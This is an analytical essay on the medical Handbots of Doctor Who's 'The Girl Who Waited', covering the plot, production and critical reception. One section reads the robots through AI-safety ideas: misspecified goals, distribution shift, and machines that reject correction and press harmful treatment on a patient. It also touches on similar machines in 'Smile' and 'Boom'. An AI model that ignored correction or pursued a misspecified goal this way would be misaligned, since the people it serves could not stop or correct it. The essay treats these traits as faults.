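# The Medical Robots of Doctor Who's "The Girl Who Waited"

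## The story and how the Handbots work

"The Girl Who Waited" is an episode of *Doctor Who*, the BBC's science-fiction series about an alien time traveller called the Doctor. He is a Time Lord, so he has two hearts and can usually regenerate (grow a new body) when he would otherwise die. He usually travels with companions in the TARDIS, a time machine that looks like a blue police box. In this episode Matt Smith plays the Doctor, and his companions are a young married couple, Amy Pond (Karen Gillan) and Rory Williams (Arthur Darvill). Tom MacRae wrote the episode and Nick Hurran directed it. BBC One broadcast it on 10 September 2011 as the tenth episode of the sixth series. The title refers to Amy, who first met the Doctor when she was seven and then waited twelve years to see him again, as Steven Cooper recalls in Slant Magazine's *Doctor Who Recap*.

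The episode's monsters are the Handbots, white, faceless hospital robots that pursue Amy to treat her. She isn't ill, and the Doctor warns her that the treatment would kill her. The robots can be seen as well-meaning machines with the wrong patient, or as little more than something for the heroes to run from. Which view the episode better supports depends partly on details that go by fast on screen. TARDIS Guide's fan transcript, *The Girl Who Waited*, records the dialogue line by line, but the site still marks it as needing a check. Reviewers who quoted the episode at the time sometimes gave slightly different wording.

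### The hospital

The Doctor has promised Amy and Rory a holiday on Apalapucia, supposedly the second-best destination in the galaxy. The TARDIS lands in a blank white space with one door and two buttons. The Doctor and Rory press the button marked Green Anchor and walk into a bare waiting room. Amy, who has gone back for her phone, presses the one marked Red Waterfall, and the same door opens into a different room. A lens the size of a dinner tray, called the Time Glass, stands on a table in the waiting room, and the three of them can see and hear each other through it. After they talk briefly, the picture wobbles. When it settles, Amy complains that she has been there for a week.

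A Handbot comes in and explains some of this. The whole planet is under quarantine, and the building is the Two Streams Facility, a "kindness facility" for people infected with Chen-7, with forty thousand residents. The Doctor knows the disease as the one-day plague, because whoever catches it dies within a day. It affects only species with two hearts, such as the Apalapucians and the Time Lords. Amy and Rory are immune, but the Doctor would die without regenerating.

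The hospital responds to the plague by giving patients more time. Time runs much faster on the Red Waterfall side than on the Green Anchor side, so a patient with one day left can live for decades while a relative spends twenty-four hours in the waiting room, watching through the Time Glass. Fitting seventy years into a day would require a week to pass about every 24 seconds, which is close to what happens to Amy. The biology is less consistent, since Amy goes her whole week without eating because she doesn't feel hungry, which the Doctor attributes to the compression of time, yet people on her side of the glass still grow old.

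Rory finds the arrangement horrible, but the Doctor calls it kind because a relative can spend the day in the waiting room watching someone live instead of at a bedside watching them die. Each patient also has a separate timestream, so thousands of people can use the same corridors without meeting. When Rory later looks through the Time Glass at an empty gallery, he sees it full of blurred figures. He asks whether they are happy, and the Doctor says only that they are probably happy to be alive.

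### The thirty-six years

The Doctor pulls the Time Glass out of its table so he can use it to steer the TARDIS into Amy's timestream. This sets off an alarm, so he tells her to go into the hospital, hide somewhere safe and leave him a sign. She gets away from the Handbots, finds a hiding place among the engines that keep the timestreams apart, writes a message on the door in lipstick, and waits.

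The Doctor has to stay in the TARDIS because of the plague, so he sends Rory in wearing glasses that relay pictures and sound. But the TARDIS has arrived at the wrong point in Amy's time stream. By the time Rory meets his wife, she has been alone for thirty-six years, three months and four days, and she wears makeshift armour and carries a sword.

Older Amy hates the Doctor and tells him so through the glasses. He plans to hijack the engines, fold two points of her life together and pull younger Amy out near the beginning. Older Amy refuses to help. If younger Amy escapes, the thirty-six years never happen and older Amy stops existing, which she reasonably regards as dying. She wants Rory to take her instead. The Doctor says he could easily do that, but younger Amy would then have to live through all thirty-six years. Rory, who in effect has to choose between the two Amys, berates the Doctor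 for never checking whether a place has plague before he lands there.

Older Amy changes her mind after talking with her younger self through the Time Glass, which Rory holds up. She remembers having this conversation when she was young. Her older self refused then, so she intends to refuse now. When younger Amy asks her to do it for Rory, she agrees on condition that the TARDIS takes both of them. The Doctor says the ship could bear the paradox with some adjustments. Both Amys concentrate on the memory of dancing the Macarena at the time of their first kiss with Rory, and the engines bring them together. They then have about eight minutes to reach the TARDIS while Handbots keep arriving.

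In the gallery where the TARDIS stands, a Handbot touches younger Amy and she collapses. Rory carries her aboard. Older Amy, who has been holding off the robots behind them, runs for the ship, but the Doctor slams the door and shuts her out. He had lied when he said the TARDIS could hold both Amys. He puts Rory's hand on the latch and tells him to choose. Rory unlatches the door, but older Amy stops him. She says that if he opens it she will come in, because she doesn't want to die and won't go bravely. She gives younger Amy the days with Rory that she can't have herself. Then she asks the hospital's computer to show her Earth. A Handbot touches her, she collapses, and the TARDIS leaves. Younger Amy wakes up on board and asks where the other woman is, and the episode ends before anyone answers.

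### A Handbot at work

The Handbot in the waiting room has a blank head, a red and a green button on its torso, and one hand raised in front of it. The hand interests the Doctor because its organic skin was grown and then grafted on, and the robot sees with its fingers. He wonders aloud why nobody gave it eyes, but never finds out. The robot asks four times whether the visitors will be staying long, and stops only when the Doctor answers, "As long as it takes." He then tells it that Amy pressed the wrong button and that they are aliens who didn't know. The robot replies, "Statement rejected," recites the facts of the quarantine, tells the two men to stay in the sterile areas, and teleports away.

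In both the transcript and the scene-by-scene synopsis in the episode guide *6.10. The Girl Who Waited*, this Handbot tells the visitors to keep to the sterile sections and then teleports out. One popular plot summary wrongly says that it tries to give the Doctor and Rory medicine that would kill them, which makes the robots look more indiscriminate than they are. The only Handbot shown on the visitors' side behaves like a receptionist, and every attempt at treatment happens on the patients' side.

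Just after Amy checks in, the computer announces an unexpected visitor and advises her to seek assistance, so she calls out to the first Handbot she sees. It scans her with its hand, tells her that she is carrying "unregistered bacteria", and asks her to let it help. Amy answers that she isn't from this world and that its medicine will kill her. The Handbot again replies "Statement rejected", then adds two sentences that the robots repeat for the rest of the episode: "Do not be alarmed. This is a kindness." No robot checks her claim, although counting her hearts would have settled the question.

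She ducks away, protesting that she hates needles, which suggests the Handbot has already produced one, although the stage directions in the transcript don't mention it. The robot declares its "secondary delivery system" engaged, and its head opens to reveal a needle gun or, in Cooper's description, an array of needles and other apparatus. The shot misses. More Handbots beam in, a robot voice reports an unauthorised infection at check-in, and the Handbots chase her into the service corridors.

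None of them touches her there, so the other half of the procedure only becomes clear decades later, when older Amy warns Rory not to touch the hands. Their skin carries an anaesthetic that puts anyone the robots touch to sleep. In the hospital's garden, Rory has just walked into an invisible wall when a Handbot touches his neck and he falls over backwards. It tells him not to be alarmed and is about to fire its needle gun when Amy cuts its head off. This is the closest the episode comes to showing a full treatment, in which the hand finds the patient and puts them to sleep before the head delivers the drug.

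In the transcript, the Doctor warns Amy before she goes in not to let the robots give her anything, because they don't know that she is alien and "their kindness will kill you". A blog review of the time, *Doctor Who: Series 6, Episode 10*, quotes him as telling her not to let them touch her. Either would be sound advice, since the robots touch a patient before injecting her. But the transcript's wording fits the later scenes better, because when the Handbot touches younger Amy in the gallery, the Doctor immediately says that it is only an anaesthetic and that she will be fine, and she is.

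### How Amy stays hidden

The Handbots are not hard to beat, even though they can appear out of the air and their supply seems endless. Amy finds their first weakness by accident when she crawls behind a mesh screen beside a vent. The Handbots in the corridor, a few feet away, report that they can detect no residents. The vents carry exhaust from the temporal engines, which hold the timestreams in place. Amy makes her home in the engine room because this exhaust interferes with the robots' sensors.

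The second trick also dates from her first day. When two Handbots corner her, she grabs their sensing hands and pushes them together, and both short out. Older Amy calls this feedback and still uses it thirty-six years later. The third trick, which took more learning, uses the black box in which each Handbot records how it went offline. After older Amy puts her sword through one, she uses a home-made sonic tool to change the recorded cause from hostile to accidental. She tells Rory that she has survived by making the Handbots think she doesn't exist. She also seems to know the times of their rounds. At 2:23 she announces that the garden will be clear, and a little later she says that time is up and they are coming. When these methods fail, a Handbot can be stopped with a sword or a stout staff to the shins, and Rory stops one with the Mona Lisa.

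Much of what Amy knows comes from the Interface, the hospital's talking computer, voiced by Imelda Staunton. It introduces itself as her guide, teacher and friend, but it answers only the question it is asked. When Amy asks where in the building she can be safe, it tells her that the whole building is a safe and nurturing environment. When she asks where the Handbots can't find her, it doesn't reply. She then asks what the vents are for. The Interface tells her about the exhaust, she works out from this where to hide, and it shows her a picture of the way into the engine room. A few minutes earlier, the same voice was announcing an "unauthorised resident" throughout the chase. Nothing in the dialogue suggests that the system connects that resident with the Amy it now chats with by name and helps to hide. Older Amy says that she first had to trick it into giving her information. She has since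 reprogrammed it, and it will now tell her anything except how to escape.

Amy keeps one Handbot as a pet and has named it Rory, after her husband. She has replaced its hands with hooks and drawn a smiling face on its blank head. She says she needed the company. When her husband asks whether it is safe, she replies that she disarmed it, and he takes a moment to realise she means this literally. He looks shocked, so she tells him not to be sentimental about a robot and says he would have done the same, though the Doctor, who is listening in, doubts it.

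Tardis Wiki's *Rory (Handbot)* adds that she reprogrammed it, but in the transcript she mentions reprogramming only the black boxes and the Interface. Something has changed in the robot, though. It sits when she says "Sit down, Rory" (as does her husband), holds out the discarded glasses on a hook when they are needed, and turns its back when the couple kiss. It is unclear how it does the last two, since Handbots see with their hands and this one has none. The robot's name matters more to the plot than its actions. Younger Amy learns that her older self chose to name it after Rory rather than the Doctor or their favourite cat, and wins the argument by appealing to that affection for Rory.

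### What the medicine does

Very little about the drug in the needle gun is certain. Nobody in the episode says that it cures Chen-7, and the hospital's design suggests that it doesn't, since there would be little reason to stretch a patient's last day over a lifetime if an injection could save them. The Handbot finds bacteria in Amy that aren't on its register, presumably the ordinary ones that any human carries, and tries to treat her for those rather than for Chen-7. The episode never explains what the drug does for an Apalapucian.

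The Doctor is the only source for the claim that the medicine would kill a human. Amy tells the Handbot the same thing, but she is repeating what he told her minutes before. No human receives a dose on screen. The shot at Amy misses, her sword stops the one meant for Rory, and the TARDIS leaves as older Amy falls asleep, so whatever the robots would have done next never happens. Two other Apalapucian substances, the anaesthetic and an unexplained gas that sprays Amy as she checks in, do reach human bodies without visible harm.

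Writers on the episode differ on how certain it is that the medicine would kill Amy. Cooper writes that it would "undoubtedly" do so. In the synopsis at the head of CultBox's *Tom MacRae (‘Doctor Who’: ‘The Girl Who Waited’) interview*, from the week of the broadcast, the question is whether Rory can reach her before she is "killed by kindness". Tardis Wiki's *Apalapucian* states only that some of the planet's medicines "could be fatal" to humans.

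There is little reason to doubt the Doctor here, though the careful wording is closer to the evidence. He does lie in this episode about whether the TARDIS can hold two Amys, and he doesn't know the planet is under quarantine until a robot tells him. But he recognises Chen-7 by name, knows which species it kills, and has no obvious motive to invent a danger when he is sending Amy in among the robots alone. Everyone in the story acts as though he is right, including older Amy, who spends thirty-six years avoiding the danger he described.

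## The view that the Handbots are well-meaning machines treating the wrong patient

Darren Mooney argues in his review on the m0vie blog that the Handbots are "well-intentioned medical drones" that are only trying to help and don't realise how different Amy and Rory are from their usual patients. He compares them to other *Doctor Who* machines whose help goes badly wrong, all from scripts by Steven Moffat, who was running the series when "The Girl Who Waited" aired. In "The Empty Child" alien technology tries to rebuild a child and fails, in "The Girl in the Fireplace" drones try to repair their ship with horrible results, and in "Silence in the Library" a computer has "saved" everybody.

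The robots' talk of kindness is weak evidence that they mean well, because the hospital uses the same word for everything. In TARDIS Guide's transcript, the check-in desk offers Amy mountains and a roller coaster, all "provided for you with kindness". The robots' behaviour is better evidence. The first Handbot Amy meets asks her to let it help before it does anything else, and the one in the garden puts Rory to sleep before it brings out the needle.

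They also never turn vicious. Older Amy's false entries in the black boxes may keep the hospital from detecting that it has an enemy, but even the Handbots she fights face to face keep trying to treat her. In the final chase they cut off the departure gate, then repeat the same two sentences and bring the same anaesthetic as on her first day.

Mooney overstates the problem when he describes the machines in his list as malfunctioning and jokes about a hospital so poorly run that its staff are slaughtering the patients. Nobody in the episode dies of the treatment, and there is no sign that it harms any of the forty thousand residents. A Handbot that treats an Apalapucian the way it tries to treat Amy is presumably doing its job. The robots' fault appears only when the patient is someone like her.

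### What is wrong with the robots

The Handbots may have a misspecified goal, meaning one that differs from what a machine's makers or users really want. The Handbot tells Amy that she is carrying unregistered bacteria and immediately moves to treat her. The Apalapucians presumably wanted their robots to help sick people, but gave them the easier rule of treating anything that isn't on the register. That rule nearly matches the purpose inside a sealed plague hospital, where an unrecorded microbe is probably harmful, but it leads the robots to treat a healthy human as a patient.

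But this rule rests on a single line of dialogue, and other scenes don't fit it well. The Handbot in the waiting room scans the room while Rory is there, presumably carrying much the same bacteria as his wife, and doesn't try to treat him. In the garden, after he has moved to the patients' side, another Handbot puts him to sleep and prepares to inject him without mentioning bacteria. The real rule could simply be to treat any stranger found among the patients, though a scan of a whole room may be cruder than a scan of one person and so may have missed Rory's bacteria.

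To repair a bad goal, the makers would have to change what triggers the treatment, so that a robot injects people because they are ill and not because it has failed to recognise something. That would have spared Amy, who was healthy, but if she had caught a real infection, the robot would have had a good reason to give her the same dangerous drug.

The drug is dangerous because the robots don't know enough about their patient. In a hospital for Chen-7 every patient should have two hearts, and the Handbots seem unable to recognise a patient with one. This is an example of distribution shift, in which a system meets cases unlike those its makers built or trained it for. At check-in, a projected receptionist makes the same assumption, taking Amy's name and remarking that she is travelling alone, but not asking her species or how she feels.

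The hospital's announcements about Amy show that its systems detect something odd, but they never label it correctly because nobody has given them a label for a healthy alien. The makers could fix this by adding human bacteria to the register and a list of medicines that humans can't take. Amy and Rory would then be safe, but the next visitor might belong to a species that nobody had thought to add. A safer fix would be to make a Handbot stop and call for help whenever a patient doesn't match its records.

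The Doctor also blames ignorance, warning Amy that the robots don't know she is alien. But when she first meets a Handbot, she tells it all it needs to know, and it rejects her statement, just as the Handbot in the waiting room rejected the Doctor's. If ignorance were the whole problem, the robot would have stopped, or at least hesitated.

So the Handbots also lack corrigibility, a machine's readiness to let people correct or stop it. The people who should be able to correct a machine are usually its makers or operators, though, and Amy is neither. Frightened patients in a plague hospital will claim to be healthy to avoid a needle, so a robot that released everyone who said this would be useless in a quarantine. But a Handbot could check Amy's claim without believing it or, failing that, put the needle away until somebody with authority had looked at her case.

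No such person ever appears. The hospital has no living staff on screen, and nothing Amy tells the Interface seems to reach the Handbots.

The machines can be altered, as older Amy's reprogramming shows, and the Doctor goes through some technical specifications with the Interface for his rescue plan. Yet neither Amy nor the Doctor changes the rule that makes the Handbots treat humans, or mentions trying. Perhaps a home-made sonic probe can't change it, but it seems strange that older Amy has no line about it after thirty-six years of hiding.

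The Handbot's refusal to be corrected explains more than the other two faults do. A bad rule or a gap in the records can explain why the Handbot approaches Amy, but not what it does after she tells it the truth. If it paused to check at that point, it would be harmless to her even with the other two faults. Pausing to check would also protect aliens the designers had never heard of, as long as they could speak up.

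Rory can't explain that he is human, because the Handbot in the garden puts him to sleep before it says a word to him. Starting with the anaesthetic, as the usual procedure does, can silence the one person likely to know about the mistake. Even a Handbot that listened to its patients would need to check their species before touching them.

### Should the robots have known better?

MaryAnn Johanson finds the mistake hard to believe. In FlickFilosopher's *‘Doctor Who’ blogging* post on the episode, she points out that the second most beautiful spot in the galaxy must get millions or even billions of alien tourists a year, so its medical machines ought to be able to tell whether a patient is ill and whether her species can catch the disease. It particularly bothers her that a Handbot can find strange bacteria on Amy but can't tell that she has only one heart. She calls the setup "way too facile"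 and thinks a few simple bits of dialogue could have fixed it.

The best reply comes from the Handbot in the waiting room. When the Doctor says that they are aliens, it rejects the statement and immediately adds that Apalapucia is under planet-wide quarantine. It offers no other reason, so it is probably rejecting the claim because nobody from another world could have landed during the quarantine. On this reading, the tourists came before the plague, and the hospital, or at least its present rules, dates from after it. The hospital's designer could reasonably have failed to anticipate the TARDIS, which delivers three travellers to the front door without passing any border.

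This explains why the Handbots don't expect an alien, but not why they can't recognise one. A planet that popular would have been full of tourists when the quarantine began, and some would surely have been stuck there. The Doctor also calls the Apalapucians "great cultural scavengers", and their hospital borrows from other worlds. Its garden copies a governor's mansion on Shallanna, its roller coaster imitates one at a Disneyland on Clom, and its gallery displays the Mona Lisa. Since the Apalapucians had collected a portrait of a human woman, they could have told their robots that humans exist.

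Even the entrance is designed as if everyone were local. Johanson generously supposes that "Green Anchor" and "Red Waterfall" have some beautiful meaning for Apalapucians, but a stranger can't tell from the labels which button is for visitors and which is for the dying, so Amy gets into trouble before she meets any robots.

The reply only partly succeeds, and Johanson's objection stands. But it counts more against the hospital's designers, or MacRae's script, than against the idea that the robots are there to help. The script could have answered most of it with one line saying that the last tourists had left before the hospital opened.

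### Four other machines

Several other *Doctor Who* stories, some earlier and some later, feature helpful machines like the Handbots, and the machines don't all fail for the same reason.

The nanogenes of "The Empty Child" and "The Doctor Dances" (2005) are microscopic medical robots that escape from a crashed alien ambulance in wartime London. They are meant to heal the injured, but they have never met a human, and the first one they find is a dead boy in a gas mask. According to Doctor Who Guide's *The Empty Child*, they bring him back to life but take his injuries and mask for normal anatomy, then start changing everyone else to match, down to the scar on the back of his hand. When the boy's mother holds him, the nanogenes analyse her DNA, recognise it as a better guide and restore him. The Doctor spreads the update to the other victims, one of whom regrows a missing leg. The nanogenes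 do far more damage than the Handbots, but their mistake comes from missing knowledge, and they correct it as soon as they get the right information.

The Siren of "The Curse of the Black Spot" (2011), which the BBC showed four months before "The Girl Who Waited", is the virtual doctor of an alien ship trapped in the same space as a pirate ship, though she looks like a demon preying on the pirates. Her own crew died of a disease from Earth, and according to Doctor Who World's *The Siren* she then began to collect any sailor with even a small cut. She can't cure humans, so she keeps them on life support, and Tardis Wiki's *The Curse of the Black Spot (TV story)* describes her putting Rory back to sleep when Amy tries to unhook him. She lets him go only when Amy, as his wife, takes responsibility for him. Nobody corrects her general approach, but she keeps patients alive when she can't treat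 them, and she will eventually listen to a relative.

The Siren also shows how familiar the idea had become by 2011. Antenna's *Steve Thompson’s Steven Moffat’s Doctor Who* (2011), a post on a media-studies blog, traced her back to the nanogenes. It used the phrase "textbook Moffat" for automated technology that saves people while they mistake it for evil, although Moffat hadn't written the Siren's episode. The formula fits the Siren better than the Handbots, because Amy has good reason to run from them if the Doctor is right about the medicine.

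In "Smile" (2017), swarms of tiny robots called the Vardy run a human colony, and larger robots with emoji faces deal with the people. The robots' job is to keep the colonists happy. According to TVmaze's recap, a woman dies of natural causes and the others grieve. The Vardy know nothing about grief, so they identify it as an enemy of happiness and kill anyone who shows it, which causes more grief and more killing. This is a much clearer case of a misspecified goal than anything in the Two Streams Facility. The Vardy do at least notice that the Doctor has two hearts, but they conclude that he is two people and serve him two meals. Nobody manages to reason with them, and the Doctor stops the killing by wiping their programming. A Houston Press critic thought the episode was little more than a combination of the Handbots and the Vashta Nerada, an earlier *Doctor Who* monster that strips its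 victims to the bone. The comparison with the Handbots is partly fair, because both sets of robots treat a harmless human condition as a disease.

The ambulances of "Boom" (2024) are a different sort of machine, though they seem to belong to the same family. Made by the arms manufacturer Villengard, they patrol a battlefield for wounded soldiers. In TV Fanatic's *Boom* recap, one of them finds a soldier who will be blind for another four weeks and tells him that it must destroy him. downthetubes' *In Review* calls this an instant cost-benefit analysis, and Head Over Feels' *Doctor Who Series 14, Episode 3* (2024) says the ambulance's task is to work out whether the wounded are worth patching up. The machine identifies the man's injury correctly, and by its makers' standards it hasn't made a mistake. Villengard profits from keeping the war going, and the enemy doesn't exist. Another soldier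 dies while trying to reconfigure an ambulance. The machines change their behaviour only after a digital copy of the first victim gets into Villengard's systems and ends the war. One of them then treats the Doctor's injured companion properly.

The word "well-meaning" has to describe the people behind a machine as much as the machine. In "Boom", Villengard's ambulances kill because of what Villengard wants. Nothing suggests that the Apalapucians want anything from the Handbots except care for the sick, so the Handbots are much more like the nanogenes than the ambulances, and Mooney is right to group them with the nanogenes.

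Nobody corrects the Handbots. The Doctor can't enter the hospital because of the plague, and Rory has come only to fetch his wife. When the TARDIS leaves, the robots would still inject any human who pressed the wrong button. Even the older Amy's tampering is undone, because according to the Doctor her years there never happened.

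## The view that the robots are mainly an obstacle, and how the episode was received

Nobody in the hospital could correct a Handbot, partly because MacRae wrote almost everyone out. He told CultBox that early drafts had a couple of extra characters who explained what was going on and then disappeared, but their parts were so small that he dropped them. He worried that an episode of *Doctor Who* ought to have lots of people in costumes. Nobody else on the production minded, so he decided the emptiness was a strength and made the hospital as empty as he could. Apart from the three regulars, the finished episode has only a hologram at the check-in desk, the voice of the Interface, and the Handbots.

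With so little else on screen, the robots are easy to see as mainly an obstacle. On this view, the episode is about a marriage, and the Handbots are there to keep Amy in hiding and give the heroes something to run from. Almost any monster could fill that role, so whether the Handbots mean well hardly matters.

### How the episode was made

MacRae's only earlier story for the series, a 2006 two-parter, was built around a monster because it brought back the Cybermen. This time he had no brief. Around September 2010 he took the producers an idea that had grown out of a prop, the big magnifying lens that became the Time Glass. Older Amy didn't appear until near the end of the original draft. But once they had the idea of two Amys, MacRae says, "all you wanted to do was watch her", so he introduced her earlier and cut some of his cleverer science-fiction ideas to make room. These changes turned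 a "sci-fi prison break story" into one with a simple plot and complicated feelings.

The Handbots were presumably the guards in the prison break. MacRae doesn't list the ideas he dropped, so we can't tell whether he cut any material about the robots. He says that roughly the first twenty pages never really changed. If those pages match the opening of the finished episode, they include Amy's first meeting with a Handbot, and the robots' fatal kindness was in the script before the marriage became its focus.

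Other decisions favoured the couple. Executive producer Beth Willis insisted on keeping Amy's speech about Rory being the most beautiful man she had ever met. An older actress was originally going to play older Amy, but Gillan volunteered to do it herself. She wore prosthetics and padding, and worked with voice and movement coaches. The robots seem to have been a lower priority, since one draft had a Handbot's severed hand walking about by itself and the finished episode doesn't.

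The budget shaped the hospital's look. MacRae guessed that his episode had the cheapest sets of any *Doctor Who*, since they were "just white walls and door frames". But he had always imagined plain white spaces, and wanted the hospital to look neutral rather than unfriendly. Matt Hills, reviewing the episode for Doctor Who News, also suspected that the sets were designed to save money, but he thought the designer, Michael Pickwoad, had made Amy's life more horrible by surrounding her with so much emptiness. Blank white robots suit this building and would look odd almost anywhere else.

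The schedule also mattered, because since 2006 the series had often made a "Doctor-lite" episode, in which the lead actor has a small part so that he can film another episode at the same time. Smith's scenes took only a few days, according to WhatCulture's *TV Review*. The plague gives the Doctor a reason to stay in the TARDIS.

The plague can't hurt Amy, so the plot needs another source of danger. Without one, she would spend thirty-six years lonely but safe, with a garden and a roller coaster and no need for a sword. The Handbots provide that danger. This is probably the best argument for seeing them as an obstacle, since it explains why they are in the story without relying on what they might mean.

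MacRae himself called the Handbots "my monsters". He was on set one day, watching someone feed the performers lunch because they couldn't reach their own mouths. The phrase is affectionate, and in *Doctor Who* "monster" covers nearly anything that chases people, so it is weak evidence that he saw the robots mainly as an obstacle.

The working titles are more interesting. The script began as "The Visitors' Room", became "Visiting Hour", and was then called "Kindness" before it got its final name. (A rumour had it as "The Green Anchor". In Doctor Who TV's *MacRae on "Unusual" Episode 10*, MacRae denies this, although the title had turned up on the editor's CV.)

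The script's earlier title, "Kindness", counts against this view to some extent. It comes from the line the robots keep repeating, so it would be an odd choice if any other monster could have taken their place. But the word applies to the whole hospital and would also suit older Amy's sacrifice, and the makers later replaced it with a title about Amy. They once thought kindness could sum up the episode, and the robots were part of that, but this doesn't make the robots the main subject.

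### Would any monster have done?

The reviewer for the blog Mindless Ones saw the robots mainly as an obstacle, and liked the episode but thought that the need for a monster to fight let it down "almost fatally". The review objected that Amy would have to survive a robot attack every couple of minutes for thirty-six years, getting lucky every time, and become an expert hacker after never having shown any technical ability. If she can reprogram a computer and build a sonic screwdriver, there ought to be other ways out of her trouble. The reviewer also thought the action scenes took time from better subjects, such as how it feels for a middle-aged woman to lose her husband to a version of herself in her early twenties, and suggested that *Doctor Who* might try a story without a monster.

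The arithmetic is a bit unfair, because the robots come that often only while Rory is visiting. At other times older Amy knows how to stay hidden. The point about her skills is harder to answer. Gavin Fuller of *The Daily Telegraph* and Nick Setchfield, in the SFX review on GamesRadar+, both admired the episode but also found her technical skill unlikely. Setchfield wondered whether the girl from Leadworth could really hack into temporal engines.

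If MacRae had kept the chase but used a different monster, Amy would still have grown old alone and angry, and Rory would still have had to choose between two versions of his wife, but the last ten minutes would have been much harder to write. Because a Handbot's touch only puts people to sleep, Rory can carry younger Amy into the TARDIS, she has no say in what happens at the door, and older Amy's end is quiet. If something with claws had been waiting for older Amy, the audience would have watched Rory leave his wife to be torn apart, and would have found it difficult to forgive him or the Doctor.

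So the story needs an enemy whose touch is harmless but whose treatment is deadly, and a misguided nurse fits that description better than most monsters do. The Handbots may well be an obstacle, but MacRae couldn't have replaced them with just any other obstacle.

### Viewing figures and awards

Six million people watched the episode on the night it aired, a 26.8% share of the audience. Doctor Who Online's *6.10* lists it as the third most-watched programme that Saturday, behind *The X Factor* and *Strictly Come Dancing*. According to Doctor Who News, the final consolidated figure, which adds people who recorded the episode and watched it within seven days, was 7.60 million, a 30.8% share. That was about half a million more than the previous episode, "Night Terrors", and made "The Girl Who Waited" the 13th most-watched programme of the week. The episode also topped the September chart on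 iPlayer, the BBC's catch-up service.

The episode scored 85 on the Appreciation Index, the BBC's measure of how much people enjoy its programmes. An online panel of 19,000 adults gives the programmes they have watched marks out of ten, and the BBC converts the average into a score out of 100. Doctor Who News described 85 as just inside the "excellent" category. BBC One's average had recently reached 82, a record for the channel, according to the site's report on *The God Complex*.

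"Night Terrors" and the following week's episode, "The God Complex", both scored 86. The one-point difference is too small to be meaningful. Several critics thought "The Girl Who Waited" was far better than its neighbours, but the panel enjoyed all three about equally.

In April 2012 the episode was nominated for a Hugo, one of the main awards in science fiction, in the short dramatic presentation category. The podcast Radio Free Skaro noted that weekend that two other *Doctor Who* episodes from the same series were also nominated, "A Good Man Goes to War" and Neil Gaiman's "The Doctor's Wife", which later won. In WhovianNet's *Exclusive Interview* (2012) that June, MacRae didn't yet know the result, but he said the reviews had been so good that he nearly cried reading them.

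### What the reviewers noticed

Critics mostly praised the actors and the script. Dan Martin of *The Guardian* thought the episode had the most tearful moment of the series so far and singled out Gillan's performance as the older Amy. A few weeks later he ranked it the best episode of the series, excluding the finale. Fuller gave it four stars out of five in the *Telegraph* and admired the powerful drama MacRae made on a small budget. Neela Debnath of *The Independent* liked the paradoxes, the jokes, Rory's development and the look of the garden. Matt Risley of IGN gave it 8.5 out of 10 and praised its fresh look at Amy, but criticised its talkiness and "iffy" rules of time travel. Patrick Mulkern of *Radio Times* loved the dialogue and the ageing make-up, but wished somebody had cut older Amy's hair or turned it grey.

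Critics who mentioned the robots tended to find them feeble. Setchfield, who gave the episode five stars, called them "blank, shuffling robots" and traced them and their white surroundings to "The Mind Robber", a 1968 *Doctor Who* story that begins in a white void. Mindless Ones, *Starburst* and Den of Geek also thought of that story. The blog The Medium Is Not Enough found the robots too slow to be much of a threat. It considered the episode clever and well acted but was left cold by it, though it didn't blame the robots for that.

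J. R. Southall, in *Starburst*'s *TV Review*, found the robots "a little bit unimpressive" but excused them because "they're nurses really". He said the fights and chases were there to keep the dads happy. He adored almost everything else, comparing Gillan's performance to the best work by any companion in the series and calling the script poetry.

Southall's two remarks support different readings of the robots. If the action is only there for the dads, the robots are a fairly perfunctory obstacle. But if they are unimpressive because they are nurses, their slowness suits their role, since a nurse who approaches with one hand out, asking to help, isn't supposed to look like a predator.

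TVovermind's *Doctor Who Episode 6.10 The Girl Who Waited Review*, which gave the episode a B+, states the obstacle view most clearly. The reviewer didn't find the Handbots very scary but thought they "served their purpose", down to the repeated catchphrase. The reviewer also thought they lacked a good metaphor, and that being killed by kindness would have been a fine opportunity for one. This is better evidence for the obstacle view than a review that ignores the robots, because the reviewer looked for a meaning and didn't find one.

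Den of Geek's *Doctor Who series 6 episode 10 review* mostly praised the depth of Amy's feelings for Rory, but it also described a bleak world with "a seeming kindness that's actually anything but", where robots meant to be kind knock people out and harm them. It also liked how the robots gave older Amy a chance to be a warrior. Hills, pleased to get "monsters with a catchphrase", made a similar point about her cleverness. With the Doctor stuck in the TARDIS, Amy has to take on his role, which she does by building a sonic screwdriver and fooling the Handbots. In both accounts, the robots are useful mainly for what they bring out in Amy.

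Christopher Bahn's review for The A.V. Club was the least favourable of the main reviews, with a B−. He liked the opening banter, the three leads and the Doctor's hard choice at the end, but he thought the dilemma was too thin for a whole episode and told him little that was new about Amy and Rory. With nobody else around except a computer and some "bland, generic Handbots", the episode depended on the marriage, which he didn't think was enough to sustain it. The other critics were absorbed enough in the couple to forgive dull robots, but Bahn wasn't, and he noticed how little else the episode offered. His disappointment supports the view that the robots are mainly an obstacle at least as well as the other critics' enthusiasm does. Elsewhere he calls the Handbots "well-meaning euthanasia robots", which is only half right, since they don't intend Amy to die.

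Teresa Jusino made the most developed case for the marriage in Reactor's *Doctor Who S6, Ep 10* (2011). She argues that Amy's trust in Rory keeps her going for thirty-six years. The Doctor has let Amy down before and Rory hasn't, so when she is trapped she tells Rory, not the Doctor, to save her. In Jusino's reading, older Amy sacrifices herself for her own sake as well as Rory's, because she refuses to let her old difficulty with trusting people keep her from a happy life. Jusino says little about the Handbots beyond noting that one is creepy, one is a pet, and several provide a good fight.

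Yet after explaining what the two timestreams are for, Jusino writes the robots' catchphrase, "This is a kindness", on a line of its own. She applies it to the whole place, without giving the robots any credit.

Reviews that leave the Handbots out are limited evidence that the robots are unimportant. FictionMachine's 2025 review covers the whole plot without mentioning them. It focuses on Rory's choice and criticises the script for avoiding that choice by having older Amy suddenly give way. The omission does matter, because nobody could summarise "The Empty Child" without the gas-mask boy. But a critic with limited space has good reason to write about Gillan, who plays the same woman at two ages. PopOptiq's *Doctor Who, Ep. 6.10* says the episode worked because it put character ahead of scares, which is a judgement about its quality and leaves open what the robots mean.

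The reviews support a modest version of the view, in which people loved the episode for Amy and Rory and put up with the Handbots. But they don't show that the robots have no further meaning. Mooney counted the "killer robots" among the things that tie the episode together, Johanson took their medicine seriously enough to argue with it, and a few critics saw them as a metaphor aimed at the Doctor, which TVovermind missed.

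### Later rankings and a game

In a later essay for Eruditorum Press, Elizabeth Sandifer recalls that the episode surprised nearly all *Doctor Who* fans, because MacRae's Cybermen story had given them little reason to look forward to it. She calls it superlative character work. Some fans believe that Gillan lost interest in the part around this time, and others that the writers ran out of things for Amy to do. Sandifer thinks both groups more or less have to avoid this episode to make their case.

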